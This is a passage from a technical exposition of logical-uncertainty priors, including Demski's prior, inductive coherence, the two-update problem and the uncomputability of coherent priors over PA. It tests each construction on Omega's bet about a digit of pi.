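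With this statement in place, the process still decides the instances one at a time, and each one looks like a fair toss. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, about 10^99 instances have come out false, which is as many as the statement allows, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must all be true. If the process took the instances in random order, each would have the correct probability of 0.9. But it tends to reach short sentences first, while the tosses are still fair, so φ(7) gets a probability of about 0.5. So does φ(c), where c is the whole part of 7^7^7^7 × π, reduced modulo 10^100, because c has a short description even though it may have a hundred digits. The prior therefore gives easily described instances a probability of about 0.5, although the statement allows only 10 per cent of all instances to be false.

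A commenter on *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* thought Hahn had made a mistake. The commenter reasoned that all assignments of true and false to the instances are equally likely before conditioning. Conditioning only removes the assignments that break the 90 per cent rule, so the remaining ones should still be equally likely and every instance should have probability 0.9.

This would be correct if the process always decided the instances before the rule. But 10^100 fair coins almost never give exactly 90 per cent heads, so in nearly all the runs that accept the rule, the process drew it, or something that implies it, before most of the instances. Hahn answered with a smaller example, in which q is the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true" and the process decides a, then q, then b, then c. Among the runs that accept q, a is true in half, and b and c in a quarter each, whereas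 the symmetrical answer would be a third each.

Demski was not convinced that this was a serious problem. Conditioning on the rule removes every theory that violates it, which makes the simple theories that obey it more probable. In one of these, φ(n) holds unless n is divisible by 10, which is far simpler than a theory that settles 10^99 instances one by one. The objector then asked about a sequence that is true 90 per cent of the time with no pattern. Demski replied that the prior could still come to favor a loose theory. For example, φ(x) might hold whenever at least one of two unspecified, random-looking properties holds, which makes it true about 75 per cent of the time, or 87.5 per cent with three such properties. Demski conceded that the probabilities of the simplest instances might still stay closer to 0.5. This matters for logical coins, because a good one has no simple pattern.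 "The nth decimal digit of pi is not 7" appears to be true for about 90 per cent of n, with no known shortcut for finding the exceptions.

Besides Christiano's entropy formula, Hahn describes two possible repairs. The more promising one changes the statistic so that short instances count most. The agent would learn that an instance drawn at random according to μ is true with probability 0.9. The language has no symbols for μ, so one would have to add them and extend the definition of coherence to cover them. The other repair relies on compression. A patternless sequence of sentences, 90 per cent of them true, carries only about 0.47 bits of information per sentence, so a shorter sequence of other sentences could determine it. If the process drew sentences in groups, or favored sentences that determine many others, it might get the frequencies right without further help.

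A participant in the discussion suggested drawing sentences uniformly from a finite set instead of favoring short ones. This gives a probability of 0.9 as long as the set contains every instance. Someone objected that the prior would no longer prefer simple theories, so it could not serve as a general theory of induction.

### Sampling programs instead of sentences

*Inductive Coherence* keeps Demski's process but draws programs instead of sentences. A universal computer reads random bits and prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process adds the whole list if it is consistent with the theory built so far, and otherwise discards the program. A single draw can therefore add infinitely many axioms. As *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes, this lets the modified prior give positive probability to some infinite lists of sentences. This matters for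 PA because its induction axioms form an infinite list.

*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains how drawing a program T, as the modified process does, differs from drawing the sentence "everything that program T prints is true", as Demski's original process could. Suppose T prints only theorems. The original process might first draw the sentence "T prints at least one falsehood", and would then have to reject the sentence that everything T prints is true. The sentence it drew first can be consistent even though it is wrong, because first-order axioms cannot exclude models with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in such a model T might print a falsehood at a step with one of those numbers. In the modified process, an earlier program could block T only by contradicting particular sentences that T prints, and no consistent list contradicts a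 theorem. So the modified process eventually draws T and accepts everything it prints, including theorems whose proofs the process has not found.

The computable approximation works in stages. At stage n it draws 2^n programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and checks the lists for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2^n. M_n(A) is the chance that A survives. *Inductive Coherence* proves that these stages have the property in its title, which an earlier series of forum posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, studied as "uniform coherence" and proved for the modified prior, crediting the proof mainly to Fallenstein. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if some program writes out the nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. The stages are inductively coherent if

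1. M_n of a contradiction tends to 0;
2. M_n(A_n) converges whenever the sequence A_n is quickly computable and each A_n provably implies A_(n+1);
3. M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true.

The last condition is the main requirement. If every A_n is a theorem, let B_n and C_n both be a fixed contradiction. The theory then proves that exactly one of the three is true, so M_n(A_n) must tend to 1. This holds for any quickly computable sequence of theorems, even if their proofs are far too long to find by stage n. Similarly, if two quickly computable sequences are provably equivalent, sentence by sentence, the difference between their probabilities must tend to 0. The limit is also coherent, because a single sentence repeated forever is a quickly computable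 sequence.

Under inductive coherence, if φ(n) is provable for every n, the probability of φ(n) at stage n tends to 1. But as a comment on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out, the probability that φ(x) holds for every x can stay well below 1. Inductive coherence also does not ensure sensible odds on facts that no fast method can predict, such as 10 per cent for the claim that a remote decimal digit of pi is 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers had worked out how to recognize provable patterns and how to assign such odds, but found it difficult to do both at once. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues later did both.

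The guarantee is partly a drawback for Omega's bet. Known methods find the nth binary digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so a program can quickly list the true sentences about pi's digits. By the theorem, M_n then assigns probability close to 1 to the correct nth digit for all large enough n. An agent that consults M_n for such an n is therefore nearly certain of the logical coin's outcome, even though it never asked for the digit.

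The modified prior also learns badly from ordinary data. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Each flip is represented by a sentence, and the agent conditions on the results so far before predicting the next one. A program may print sentences about any subset of the flips. Among programs that predict every flip, the total weight of those that have made no mistakes shrinks by a constant factor per flip. Even with the best possible forecasts, the loss is about 0.88 bits a flip, so after 1,000 flips about 2^−881 of the weight is left. A program that makes its first prediction at flip 1,001 has made no mistakes before then, and it needs only perhaps 20 bits to specify the number 1,001. Such programs therefore dominate the prediction for flip 1,001, and the earlier flips have done nothing to select the good ones among them.

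The post calls this proof sketch incomplete because it does not rule out that programs that produce output only occasionally might correct the prediction. It also suggests that Demski's original prior may have the same fault. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that natural approximations of the modified prior also favor silence too much on mathematical sequences, when the agent has had time to compute all the earlier terms but not the next one.

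### Conditioning and starting again

An agent can take in a new axiom either by conditioning the finished prior on it or by adding it to the starting theory and running the construction again. For Demski's prior, the two methods give different results, even on the stock of six sentences. Suppose the new axiom is "not (A and B)". Conditioning removes the theory in which both are true and leaves A with a probability of 35/(35 + 35 + 34) = 35/104, or about 0.34. Starting again with the axiom gives 3/8, or about 0.38, as shown in the last row before the totals. The results differ because conditioning keeps the runs that decided A or B before the axiom came up, and those runs have different odds.

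Demski and Garrabrant named this the two-update problem and found it in every random-extension prior they tried. The problem matters for the thin prior that Benson-Tilsen wants. Rerunning the construction for each new record of results gives a function P[o] that violates the ratio condition, so the agent no longer judges all its policies by a single set of weights.

One could remove the disagreement by defining the prior for a larger theory as the original prior conditioned on the new axioms, but the same problem returns when the agent calculates the prior. Each proof it finds changes its current approximation, and this change doesn't follow Bayes' theorem either. Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" shows why that might matter. Two agents share a prior and want to know whether φ(x) holds for every x, which is true but not provable from their axioms. Both have a machine that checks φ(x) for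 any given x but gets slower as x grows. The agent with more computing power has already proved φ(x) for many small x while calculating its prior, so those cases have probability 1 and it learns nothing until the machine confirms larger ones. The weaker agent can learn quickly from the small cases and may become confident in the general law sooner. Christiano suggested possible solutions. For instance, proving a case while calculating the prior might raise the probability of the law as much as observing it would, but it is hard to make a prior behave like that.

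A natural remedy is to start with a distribution that ignores logical relations between sentences and condition it on every proof. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* first tries this with an independent fair coin for each sentence. Suppose a proof shows that A implies a fresh sentence C, meaning one not involved in any earlier proof. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, the one where A is true and C is false, so the probability of A drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and its odds halve. A proof that a fresh sentence implies A doubles the odds. There are infinitely many proofs of both kinds, since for any D, A implies "A or D", and "A and D" implies A. The odds therefore never settle on an intermediate value, and if A is undecidable, the order of the proof search can push its probability toward 0 or toward 1. Seven halvings in a row would make the agent refuse Omega's offer, just as adding seven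 irrelevant sentences to Hahn's stock did.

Algorithmic probability over strings of truth values does no better. The strings that respect logic have total probability 0 under it, so conditioning on them with Bayes' theorem would require dividing by 0. Fallenstein suggested using machines with an oracle that tells them whether any program halts. Some of these machines print logically consistent strings, but the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. Another option is to let ordinary programs print true sentences in any order. Logically consistent outputs then have positive probability, but some programs print neither A nor "not A", so the probabilities of the two add up to less than 1. Filling the gaps by drawing more programs leads back to the modified Demski prior and its two kinds of update.

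Garrabrant or Fallenstein then came up with "backup machines". A backup machine writes down a truth value for every sentence in order. It can go back and change a value, provided it hasn't already changed that value since it last changed an earlier one. This means each value can change only finitely often and eventually settles, though nobody can tell when. A backup machine can start by marking everything false and correct a mark whenever it finds a proof. Every sentence therefore gets a value, and logic has positive probability, so conditioning on it makes sense. It remained unclear whether the prior is still limit-computable after that conditioning. Sam Eisenstat later found a different solution, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It runs Demski's process but requires only propositional consistency, and it treats proofs as evidence.

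### Which approximation to use

An agent has to judge its policies by one particular approximation to the prior. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* makes the same point about betting. A bettor must use a computable function P_t(A), and the theory requires only that P_t(A) approach P(A) as t grows.

Inductive coherence does not determine which t to use either. If the first million stages of an inductively coherent sequence are changed arbitrarily, the limit stays the same and the sequence is still inductively coherent, because all three conditions concern only what happens as n goes to infinity. One such change could give the digit 1 a probability of 0.9 at stage 1,000, so that the agent pays Omega, and another could give it 0.001, so that the agent refuses.

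This could happen without any tampering under Demski's sampling method. Suppose the method starts from enough axioms to settle the digit, which is in fact 0. Suppose also that the first 1,000 samples split evenly because the search for contradictions is still too short, and that all later samples are correct. After 10,000 samples, the estimate for the digit 1 is 501/10,002, or about 0.05, and paying is worth about $406. After 100,000 samples, the estimate is about 0.005, and paying is worth about −$49. The agent's policy switches from paying to refusing at around 50,600 samples, a number that depends on how fast the search finds contradictions. The convergence theorem holds whether the agent stops before or after that point. If the agent prefers the later estimate because it is closer to the limit, it will refuse Omega's offer, since the digit 1 has probability 0 in the limit.

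## What full coherence costs: certainty about digits and loss of computability

A random-extension prior is coherent, but a program can only approximate it, and the agent's policy may depend on where the approximation stops. Choosing a different coherent distribution does not help, because no program can compute any distribution that is coherent over PA. Every such distribution is also certain of every digit of pi.

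### A calculation is a proof

Suppose a program that calculates the millionth binary digit of pi halts with output 0, and let "the digit is 1" abbreviate the sentence that this program outputs 1. The program's run is a finite list of states, each following from the last by a fixed rule. If we code the states as numbers, each step becomes a claim about particular sums and products. PA proves every true claim of this kind, because its axioms reduce any sum or product of particular numbers to repeated counting by one. Joining these proofs gives a proof that the program outputs 0. As *Inductive Coherence* notes, a record of the program's execution is sufficient proof. PA also proves that the program has only one output, so it refutes "the digit is 1", and a coherent distribution gives that sentence probability 0.

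An agent with such a prior behaves as if it had calculated the digit before choosing its policy. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay Omega and receives nothing. If the digit is 1, it adopts a policy of paying, certain that Omega will never ask. But in Nesov's version of the bet, it still doesn't receive the $10,000, because Omega's substitution makes the agent's prior certain of 0.

### Doubting the axioms

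A distribution that is coherent over PA can still leave some sentences uncertain. Yuan describes this uncertainty as being about which model of PA is the true natural numbers. For example, an agent that comes to believe that PA is consistent can condition on that sentence and rule out the models in which it is false. But the digits of pi are the same in all models of PA, so the agent can't be uncertain about the digit in this way.

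One might therefore require the prior to be coherent only with respect to pure logic, with no built-in axioms about numbers. Hutter recommends something like this in Laurent's mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013). He suggests that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the axioms of PA as hypotheses and the facts of arithmetic as data, and that the posterior probability will then converge to 1.

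This moves the uncertainty to the wrong place. Robinson arithmetic is a short, finite list of axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It lacks PA's induction axioms, and it is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, but it can carry out any particular calculation. Because the list is finite, one can join the axioms into a single sentence, Q. If the digit is 0, then "if Q, the digit is 0" is a theorem of pure logic. Every coherent distribution gives it probability 1, so

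P(Q and the digit is 1) = 0,

and therefore

P(the digit is 1) ≤ P(not Q).

Given Robinson arithmetic (Q), the digit is as certain as before, so the probability of the wrong digit can be at most the probability that Q is false. To pay Omega, the agent has to give Q a more than 1/101 chance of being false, so an agent that is 99.5 per cent sure of Q refuses. To give the digit even odds, it has to think Q is at least as likely to be false as true.

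An agent that doubts Q enough will pay, but only because it gives weight to possibilities that are irrelevant to the bet. Suppose it gives Q a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly between the two digits. Then "the digit is 1" has probability 0.05, and paying is worth $405. But in a theory where Q fails, the symbols for numbers stand for something else. Two different "numbers" might have the same successor, or adding zero to a "number" might change it. "The digit is 1" is then a claim about those other objects, whereas Omega settles the bet by running a program on an ordinary machine, which behaves as Q predicts.

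The wrong kind of doubt also leads to wrong decisions when the details change. If Omega offers $110 instead of $10,000, an agent with even odds on the digit expects to gain $5 by paying, but the agent with 0.05 refuses. In the plain bet with the bookmaker, the agent has to trust that its own calculation returns the digit, and nothing ensures this where Q fails. The uncertain part of the prior then has the same fault as a prior that tosses a separate coin for every sentence.

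### Why no program computes a coherent distribution

A distribution P is computable if some program, given a sentence A and a margin of error, always halts with a number within that margin of P(A). Suppose that P is computable and coherent over PA. One can then write a program D that contains a description of its own code and does the following:

1. It uses the program for P to estimate the probability of "D outputs 0" to within 1/4.
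2. If the estimate is more than 1/2, it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

D always halts, so PA proves what it outputs. If D outputs 0, then "D outputs 0" is a theorem and has probability 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4 and D outputs 1. If D outputs 1, then PA refutes "D outputs 0", which therefore has probability 0, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and D outputs 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such P exists.

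The argument uses P only to tell theorems from refutable sentences. These two sets are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, whatever it answers on other sentences. The weaker fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems would not have been enough, because a program for P might estimate P(A) to any precision without ever showing whether the value was exactly 1 or slightly less.

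Since Robinson arithmetic can already carry out D's calculation, the argument also applies to priors that start from bare logic. If such a prior were computable and gave Q a positive probability, one could compute

P(A and Q) / P(Q)

for every A. This would be a computable distribution coherent over Robinson arithmetic, which the program D rules out. A prior that is both computable and coherent must therefore give Q probability 0.

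A prior can be both computable and fully coherent. One such prior gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in a world with a single object, where 0 = 1 and every sum is 0, and probability 0 to every other sentence. It is computable because a program can decide whether any given sentence is true in that world. But an agent with this prior is certain that arithmetic is false, and conditioning can't change that. No prior can be fully coherent and computable and also give arithmetic a nonzero probability.

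### A scale of definability

If no coherent prior over PA is computable, how close to computable can such a prior be? Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study this question in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* for inductive logic, the project of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. They start from two demands made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that the probabilities be accessible, ideally to a machine. They take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, and they measure accessibility by the formulas needed to define the probabilities.

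Logicians grade such formulas by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". A Π1 sentence claims that every number has some property that a program can check, as in "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Σ1 sentence claims that some number has such a property. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", as in "for every input there is a number of steps after which this program halts". The negation of a Π2 sentence is Σ2, and the levels continue without end. Computable functions are at the lowest level. Limit-computable functions are one level up and are called Δ2, because both a Σ2 and a Π2 formula can define them. Some functions are not on the scale, because no formula of arithmetic defines them.

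Any coherent prior over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition is uncomputable, because computing it would solve the halting problem. The condition requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. Suppose a program can check the property. If some number has it, PA proves this, so the probability is 1. If no number has it, PA refutes each case separately, so the probability that a number up to n has it is 0 for every n, and the limit is also 0. This holds even if PA cannot prove that no number has the property. The prior is therefore right about every Σ1 sentence, and about every Π1 sentence, because each is the negation of a Σ1 sentence.

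The same reasoning applies one level up. The individual cases of a Σ2 sentence are Π1 sentences, and the prior is already right about those, so it is right about the Σ2 sentence too. Continuing in this way, Mercier and colleagues show that the prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No formula of arithmetic can define this prior. Such a formula could be used to construct another that picks out exactly the true sentences, since they are the ones with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

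The prior of Hutter and colleagues satisfies the Gaifman condition, so this result applies to it once it assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA. Demski made much the same argument to Hutter in the thread that Laurent started. Participants at a MIRI workshop had just discussed the condition and decided that it was probably a bad idea. Demski thought the condition made a prior useless for capturing uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter replied that the prior was meant as a model of induction and a theoretical gold standard for others to approximate, not as a description of uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. Hutter granted that its computability was much worse than that of algorithmic probability, which is at least limit-computable, but considered it more powerful for induction. This is a reasonable defense of a theory of induction, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to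 be uncertain about a digit.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir met the same obstacle in 1982. Their framework assigns probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and the uncertainty concerns additional "empirical" predicates. They required the probabilities to be definable only for simple sentences about those predicates. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so there is little point in having the richer language.

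Deleting the Gaifman condition from the axioms does not avoid the collapse either. If every interpretation contains only the ordinary numbers, then "some number has a given property" holds exactly when 0 has it, or 1 has it, and so on, so the Gaifman condition follows from the other axioms. To avoid the condition, one has to admit models of PA with "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and require the prior to respect only what PA proves.

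### Priors that a program can approach

With this weaker requirement, limit-computable priors exist. Demski's prior is one, and Mercier and colleagues give a simpler construction. It goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and adds each one to PA unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case it adds the negation. A program can approximate this by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation. Finding one may force it to revise later choices, but each choice changes only finitely often, so every guess eventually settles.

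The finished theory gives each sentence probability 1 or 0, so conditioning can't change any of these probabilities. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several such theories from different assumptions about the empirical predicates and take a weighted average. An agent using this mixture can learn from evidence, since the evidence may rule out some of the theories. But every theory in the mixture contains PA, so they all assign probability 1 to the same value of the digit, and the mixture does too.

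A coherent prior over PA can be no simpler than limit-computable. Functions that a program can approximate from one side fall between the computable and the limit-computable ones. If the estimates only rise, for instance, each one is a lower bound on the probability. Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent prior over PA can be approximated from one side. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), subtracting rising estimates for "not A" from 1 gives falling estimates for A. A program with both rising and falling estimates could run until they were as close as desired, so P would be computable after all.

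| Position on the scale | What a program can establish at a finite stage | Coherent priors over PA |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The probability, to any chosen accuracy | None |
| Approachable from one side | A lower bound, or an upper bound | None |
| Limit-computable | A guess, with no bound on its error | Demski's prior; the mixtures of Mercier and colleagues |
| Not definable in arithmetic | No estimates that are sure to converge | Every prior with the Gaifman condition |

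Mercier and colleagues proved the limit-computable case and consider it an advance on the Gaifman priors, but they do not think it satisfies Putnam's demand for accessible probabilities. At any finite stage, an agent cannot tell even whether its estimate is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. A limit-computable prior has no such rate, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Conditioning does not help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers and so is also only limit-computable.

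No method of approximating P, or any other coherent prior over PA, can supply the missing error bound. If a program printed a margin of error with each estimate, and that margin was always correct and shrank toward 0, we could compute P by running the program until the margin was small enough. But P is not computable.

The digit of pi is a special case, because the limit is 0 or 1 and the agent can find out which by calculating the digit. For a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, the limit may lie in between, but the agent has no general way to find it. A finite agent can therefore find the exact prior probability of a logical coin only by learning how the coin landed, which makes that probability useless for Omega's bet.

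### True sentences at the next level

The Gaifman condition may just be too strong, and perhaps a limit-computable prior could satisfy part of it. Scientists expect to become more confident in a general law as they see more cases of it. A prior could meet this expectation for true Π1 sentences, the simplest general laws, without getting every truth of arithmetic right. Demski had considered modifying his own prior to do this.

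Will Sawin showed that the modification has a drawback. If an agent's confidence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as it sees more cases, then, given some plausible coherence properties, there are short, true Π2 sentences whose probabilities approach arbitrarily low limits. The result dates from the July 2013 workshop, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announces the note that Sawin and Demski wrote about it. The note's title begins *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences*, where "computable" means that a program produces the successive approximations.

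Let P be a limit-computable prior that is coherent over PA and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Then for any positive threshold, some program halts on every input even though P gives that claim a probability below the threshold. Take a threshold of 1 per cent, and consider the Π2 sentence "program e halts on every input". If it is false, e runs forever on some input. The sentence "e never halts on this input" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1, and "e halts on every input" has probability 0. Now suppose that P gives the Π2 sentence at least 1 per cent whenever it is true. The approximations to P would eventually stay above half a per cent for the programs that halt on every input, and below it for all the others. This would give a limit-computable test for programs that halt on every input, and computability theory shows that there is no such test. The same argument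 works for any other positive threshold.

The prior of Hutter and colleagues avoids this mistake only because it isn't limit-computable. Given the axioms of PA, it is correct about Π2 sentences and everything above them. Any limit-computable substitute that still assigns probability 1 to true Π1 laws will assign probability near 0 to some true Π2 sentences. Hutter had asked for approximations that preserve the Gaifman condition at least "for hypotheses of practical interest". Sawin's result leaves some room for this, because it concerns priors that come to assign full confidence to every true Π1 sentence, and a prior might still handle a limited selection of hypotheses well. However, someone would have to specify those hypotheses, and Demski reported that Sawin had obtained bad results even from heavily restricted versions of the condition.

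Demski's original prior avoids the problem in the opposite way, by giving every consistent sentence a positive probability. This includes the false sentence that PA is inconsistent, so the true Π1 sentence that PA is consistent never reaches probability 1. That is a drawback for a theory of induction, but it makes no difference to Omega's bet, because all of these priors give the digit probability 0 or 1 once PA's axioms have probability 1.

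### Uncertainty about theories and about computations

Some early work on logical uncertainty set out to study a different question from the one Omega's bet raises. In the discussion of the MIRI paper *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, one of its authors imagined a reasoner who has a particular model of PA in mind but cannot compute which one it is, and asked what prior this reasoner should have. A distribution over complete theories is a natural answer. But the paper's introduction gives the example of someone who knows exactly how a machine works but lacks the resources to work out what it will do, and an agent facing Omega is in that position.

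A commenter on the paper doubted that it was useful to discuss a prior's properties apart from the procedure that computes it. The commenter argued that the agent's probabilities change as it makes deductions, so the whole procedure should have the desired properties. The author agreed about the procedure but still thought the ideal prior was a useful test of whether an idea was worth pursuing, and expected that researchers would have to develop the prior and its approximation together.

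Garrabrant became more critical after the attempt to build an updateless agent out of universal inductors failed, writing that early work on distributions over complete theories was mostly a distraction from the later work on uncertainty about computations. The definability results support this view for logical coins, because Omega needs a sentence it can settle by calculating, and the differences between Demski's prior, Hutter's prior and the mixtures of Mercier and colleagues concern sentences that no calculation can settle.

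One reader replied that nobody had cared about complete theories for their own sake. People had hoped that asking what a halting oracle would output would be a useful analogy for asking what a long computation will output. The reader still found the analogy useful but thought it was time to move on to "smaller and better things".

The result of a day's computing is as inaccessible to an agent with a minute to think as the oracle's answers are to any program, and Demski's construction shows one way to spread probability over inaccessible answers. The analogy is limited because the agent may get the day's result tomorrow, and its prior has to allow for this. No program ever receives the oracle's full list of answers, so a theory of that case can ignore how an agent should respond to them. Demski and Garrabrant treat "logical updatelessness" as a separate open problem because updateless decision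 theory is very Bayesian and logical uncertainty is much less so.

At the end of their paper, Mercier and colleagues also turn to impossible worlds. They suggest distributions over sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Such a prior would not have to know every theorem of PA. It would only have to satisfy

P(B | A and (if A then B)) = 1,

so that an agent that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, can conclude B. They want a middle ground between knowing every theorem and being ignorant of all logical relations between sentences. Their condition is only a minimum, however. The prior that tosses separate coins already satisfies it, and still gets both bets wrong.

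## Distributions built from short proofs

A prior that respects every consequence of PA assigns probability 1 to the correct value of the millionth digit of pi, while one that respects only propositional logic may fail to connect the digit with the agent's own calculation or with Omega's prediction. Several constructions are meant to improve on both by enforcing consistency only as far as a limited reasoner can check it.

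### Coherence over a finite stock of sentences

The simplest case is Hahn's mathematician, whose probabilities must be coherent only on a finite set S of sentences. A proof counts only if every sentence in it belongs to S, but it may have any number of lines. Suppose a program takes a million steps to find the digit, and S contains a description of the program's state after each step and everything else a proof needs to connect them. A mathematician who is certain of the axioms must then be certain of the digit, even though the proof has millions of lines. If S lacks the description of the state after step 500,000, and nothing else in S lets a proof get past that step, the digit can have probability 1/2. Whether the agent pays Omega may therefore depend on one missing sentence.

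Many people have suggested that when A implies B, a reasoner can be less sure of B than of A until it has proved the implication. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that all such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. If the calculation lies outside S, coherence on S allows the digit any probability from 0 to 1, so an agent should pay Omega under some of the permitted priors and refuse under others.

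Christiano developed a more practical version in a 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to the abstract MIRI published, the report gives a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. Christiano says the main difficulty is relaxing consistency without giving up useful inferences or correct updating.

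### Theories with no short contradiction

Slepnev and Christiano worked on the problem at a MIRI workshop in September 2013, and Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes two attempts that failed and one that seemed to work. They started from the method Fallenstein and Christiano had used to complete a theory at random, which tosses a coin for each candidate axiom that the theory so far neither proves nor refutes. They replaced its consistency check with a check for "local consistency", meaning that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction. They hoped the resulting distribution would include inconsistent theories, such as those with a wrong digit of pi.

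However, this process can reach a dead end. Suppose the digit is 0 and the theory so far is PA plus "the digit is 1". Refuting this theory requires writing out the program's run, which takes, say, a million lines. If "short" means at most 600,000 lines, the theory is locally consistent. Now let A be a true description of the program's state halfway through the run. Adding "not A" allows a refutation of about 500,000 lines, which traces the first half of the run. Adding A allows a refutation of about the same length, which starts from the halfway state and traces the second half to get 0. The process can accept neither A nor "not A", so it cannot continue.

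This never happens with full consistency, because the two refutations together refute the original theory. Here the combined proof is a million lines long, so the local check misses it. Slepnev considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but they might have oscillated forever, and the participants dropped the idea.

A post from early 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, uses a construction by Fallenstein that avoids dead ends. It tosses a fair coin for every sentence at once, then conditions on the absence of short contradictions:

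P_D(A) = P_0(A | there is no contradiction of length D or less).

This is like tossing all the coins again whenever the results contain a short contradiction. Sentences longer than D keep probability 1/2, and each theorem gets probability 1 once D is large enough.

For P_D to be uncertain about the digit in Omega's bet, D would have to be very small. The coins also decide the sentences that describe the program's states, so any assignment with the wrong digit must contain an error at some step, and the resulting contradiction involves only that step. The post therefore compares D to the memory a calculation uses rather than the time it takes. Known methods find a single binary digit of pi using very little memory, so P_D is certain of the digit once D is large enough to cover one small step, even if the whole calculation has millions of steps.

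The post evaluates each of an agent's actions by conditioning P_D on it, using the greatest D that still leaves the action possible. This gives sensible answers in simple problems, where an action's consequences are much easier to prove than the agent's choice. In Omega's bet, though, a D large enough to almost determine the agent's choice has probably already determined the digit.

In the discussion, one commenter doubted that P_D converges for undecidable sentences as D grows. Another proposed a variant that goes through the sentences in order, tosses a coin for each, and, whenever it finds a contradiction, reverses its choice for the latest sentence involved. As stated, this variant can get stuck in the same way, switching between A and "not A" forever. To avoid this, it would have to combine the two refutations and revise an earlier choice. Every choice would then eventually settle, but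 the result would be a complete, consistent theory, with no uncertainty about the digit.

### A quality score for inconsistent theories

Slepnev and Christiano next tried to measure how close a theory is to being consistent. They considered complete theories, which assign true or false to every sentence but may be inconsistent. The "quality" of a theory is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, such as that "A and B" is true only if A is true. Consistent theories have quality 1. The quality of a sentence is the highest quality of any theory that contains it.

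This was meant to let Omega work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Slepnev and Christiano said that A counterfactually implies B when "A and B" has the same quality as A. Intuitively, the most nearly consistent theory containing A then also contains B.

The definition fails for Con(PA), the sentence that PA is consistent. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus the negation of Con(PA) are both consistent and have quality 1. Under the definition, PA therefore counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

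Ties cause the trouble because the definition requires only one of the best theories to contain B. Requiring all of them to contain B would solve this problem, but the score would still be hard to use in Omega's bet. The best theory with a wrong digit breaks whichever constraints carry the least weight. Suppose the digit is 1, and the agent and Omega calculate it by different methods. Changing both calculations might reduce the theory's quality more than breaking the link between them. In that case, the best theory with the digit 0 is one where the agent's calculation still returns 1. An agent that pays only when it gets 1 would then appear willing to pay when the digit is 0.

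Quality is also not a probability. If the digit is 0 and the best theory with the digit 1 has quality 0.999, the two qualities add up to 1.999, so an agent cannot use them directly to calculate an expected payoff.

### Weighting proofs by length

The successful attempt began with a similar problem about actions. Let A be a program that returns the agent's action, and let U be a program that contains A and returns the agent's utility. If the agent doesn't take action 1, then "A() = 1" is false, and PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = u" for every value of u. Some of these proofs derive the utility from how U uses the action. Others simulate the agent, show that it doesn't take action 1, and derive an absurd payoff from the false premise. Slepnev calls the first kind natural and the second spurious. Natural proofs look better because they don't rely on fully simulating the agent, which often makes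 them shorter.

The discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had already produced a rule for choosing between two implications that share a false premise but have incompatible conclusions, which is to trust the one with the shorter proof. Omega can use the same rule when the digit is 1. It looks for a proof of "if the digit is 0, the agent pays" and a proof of "if the digit is 0, the agent does not pay", then compares their lengths.

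One participant objected that some digits might have very short proofs, and asked why an agent should lose money because it can't arrange a shorter proof about its own behavior. The reply was that a logical coin perhaps has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as obvious as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the outcome in advance and had no reason to commit itself.

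At the workshop, Slepnev and Christiano turned the rule into probabilities. The length of a proof is no guide by itself, because in a complicated problem every relevant proof may be long. They therefore compared lengths within a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. If the proofs have lengths L₁, L₂, ..., and a proof of length L has weight f(L), the probability of the first outcome is

f(L₁) / (f(L₁) + f(L₂) + ...).

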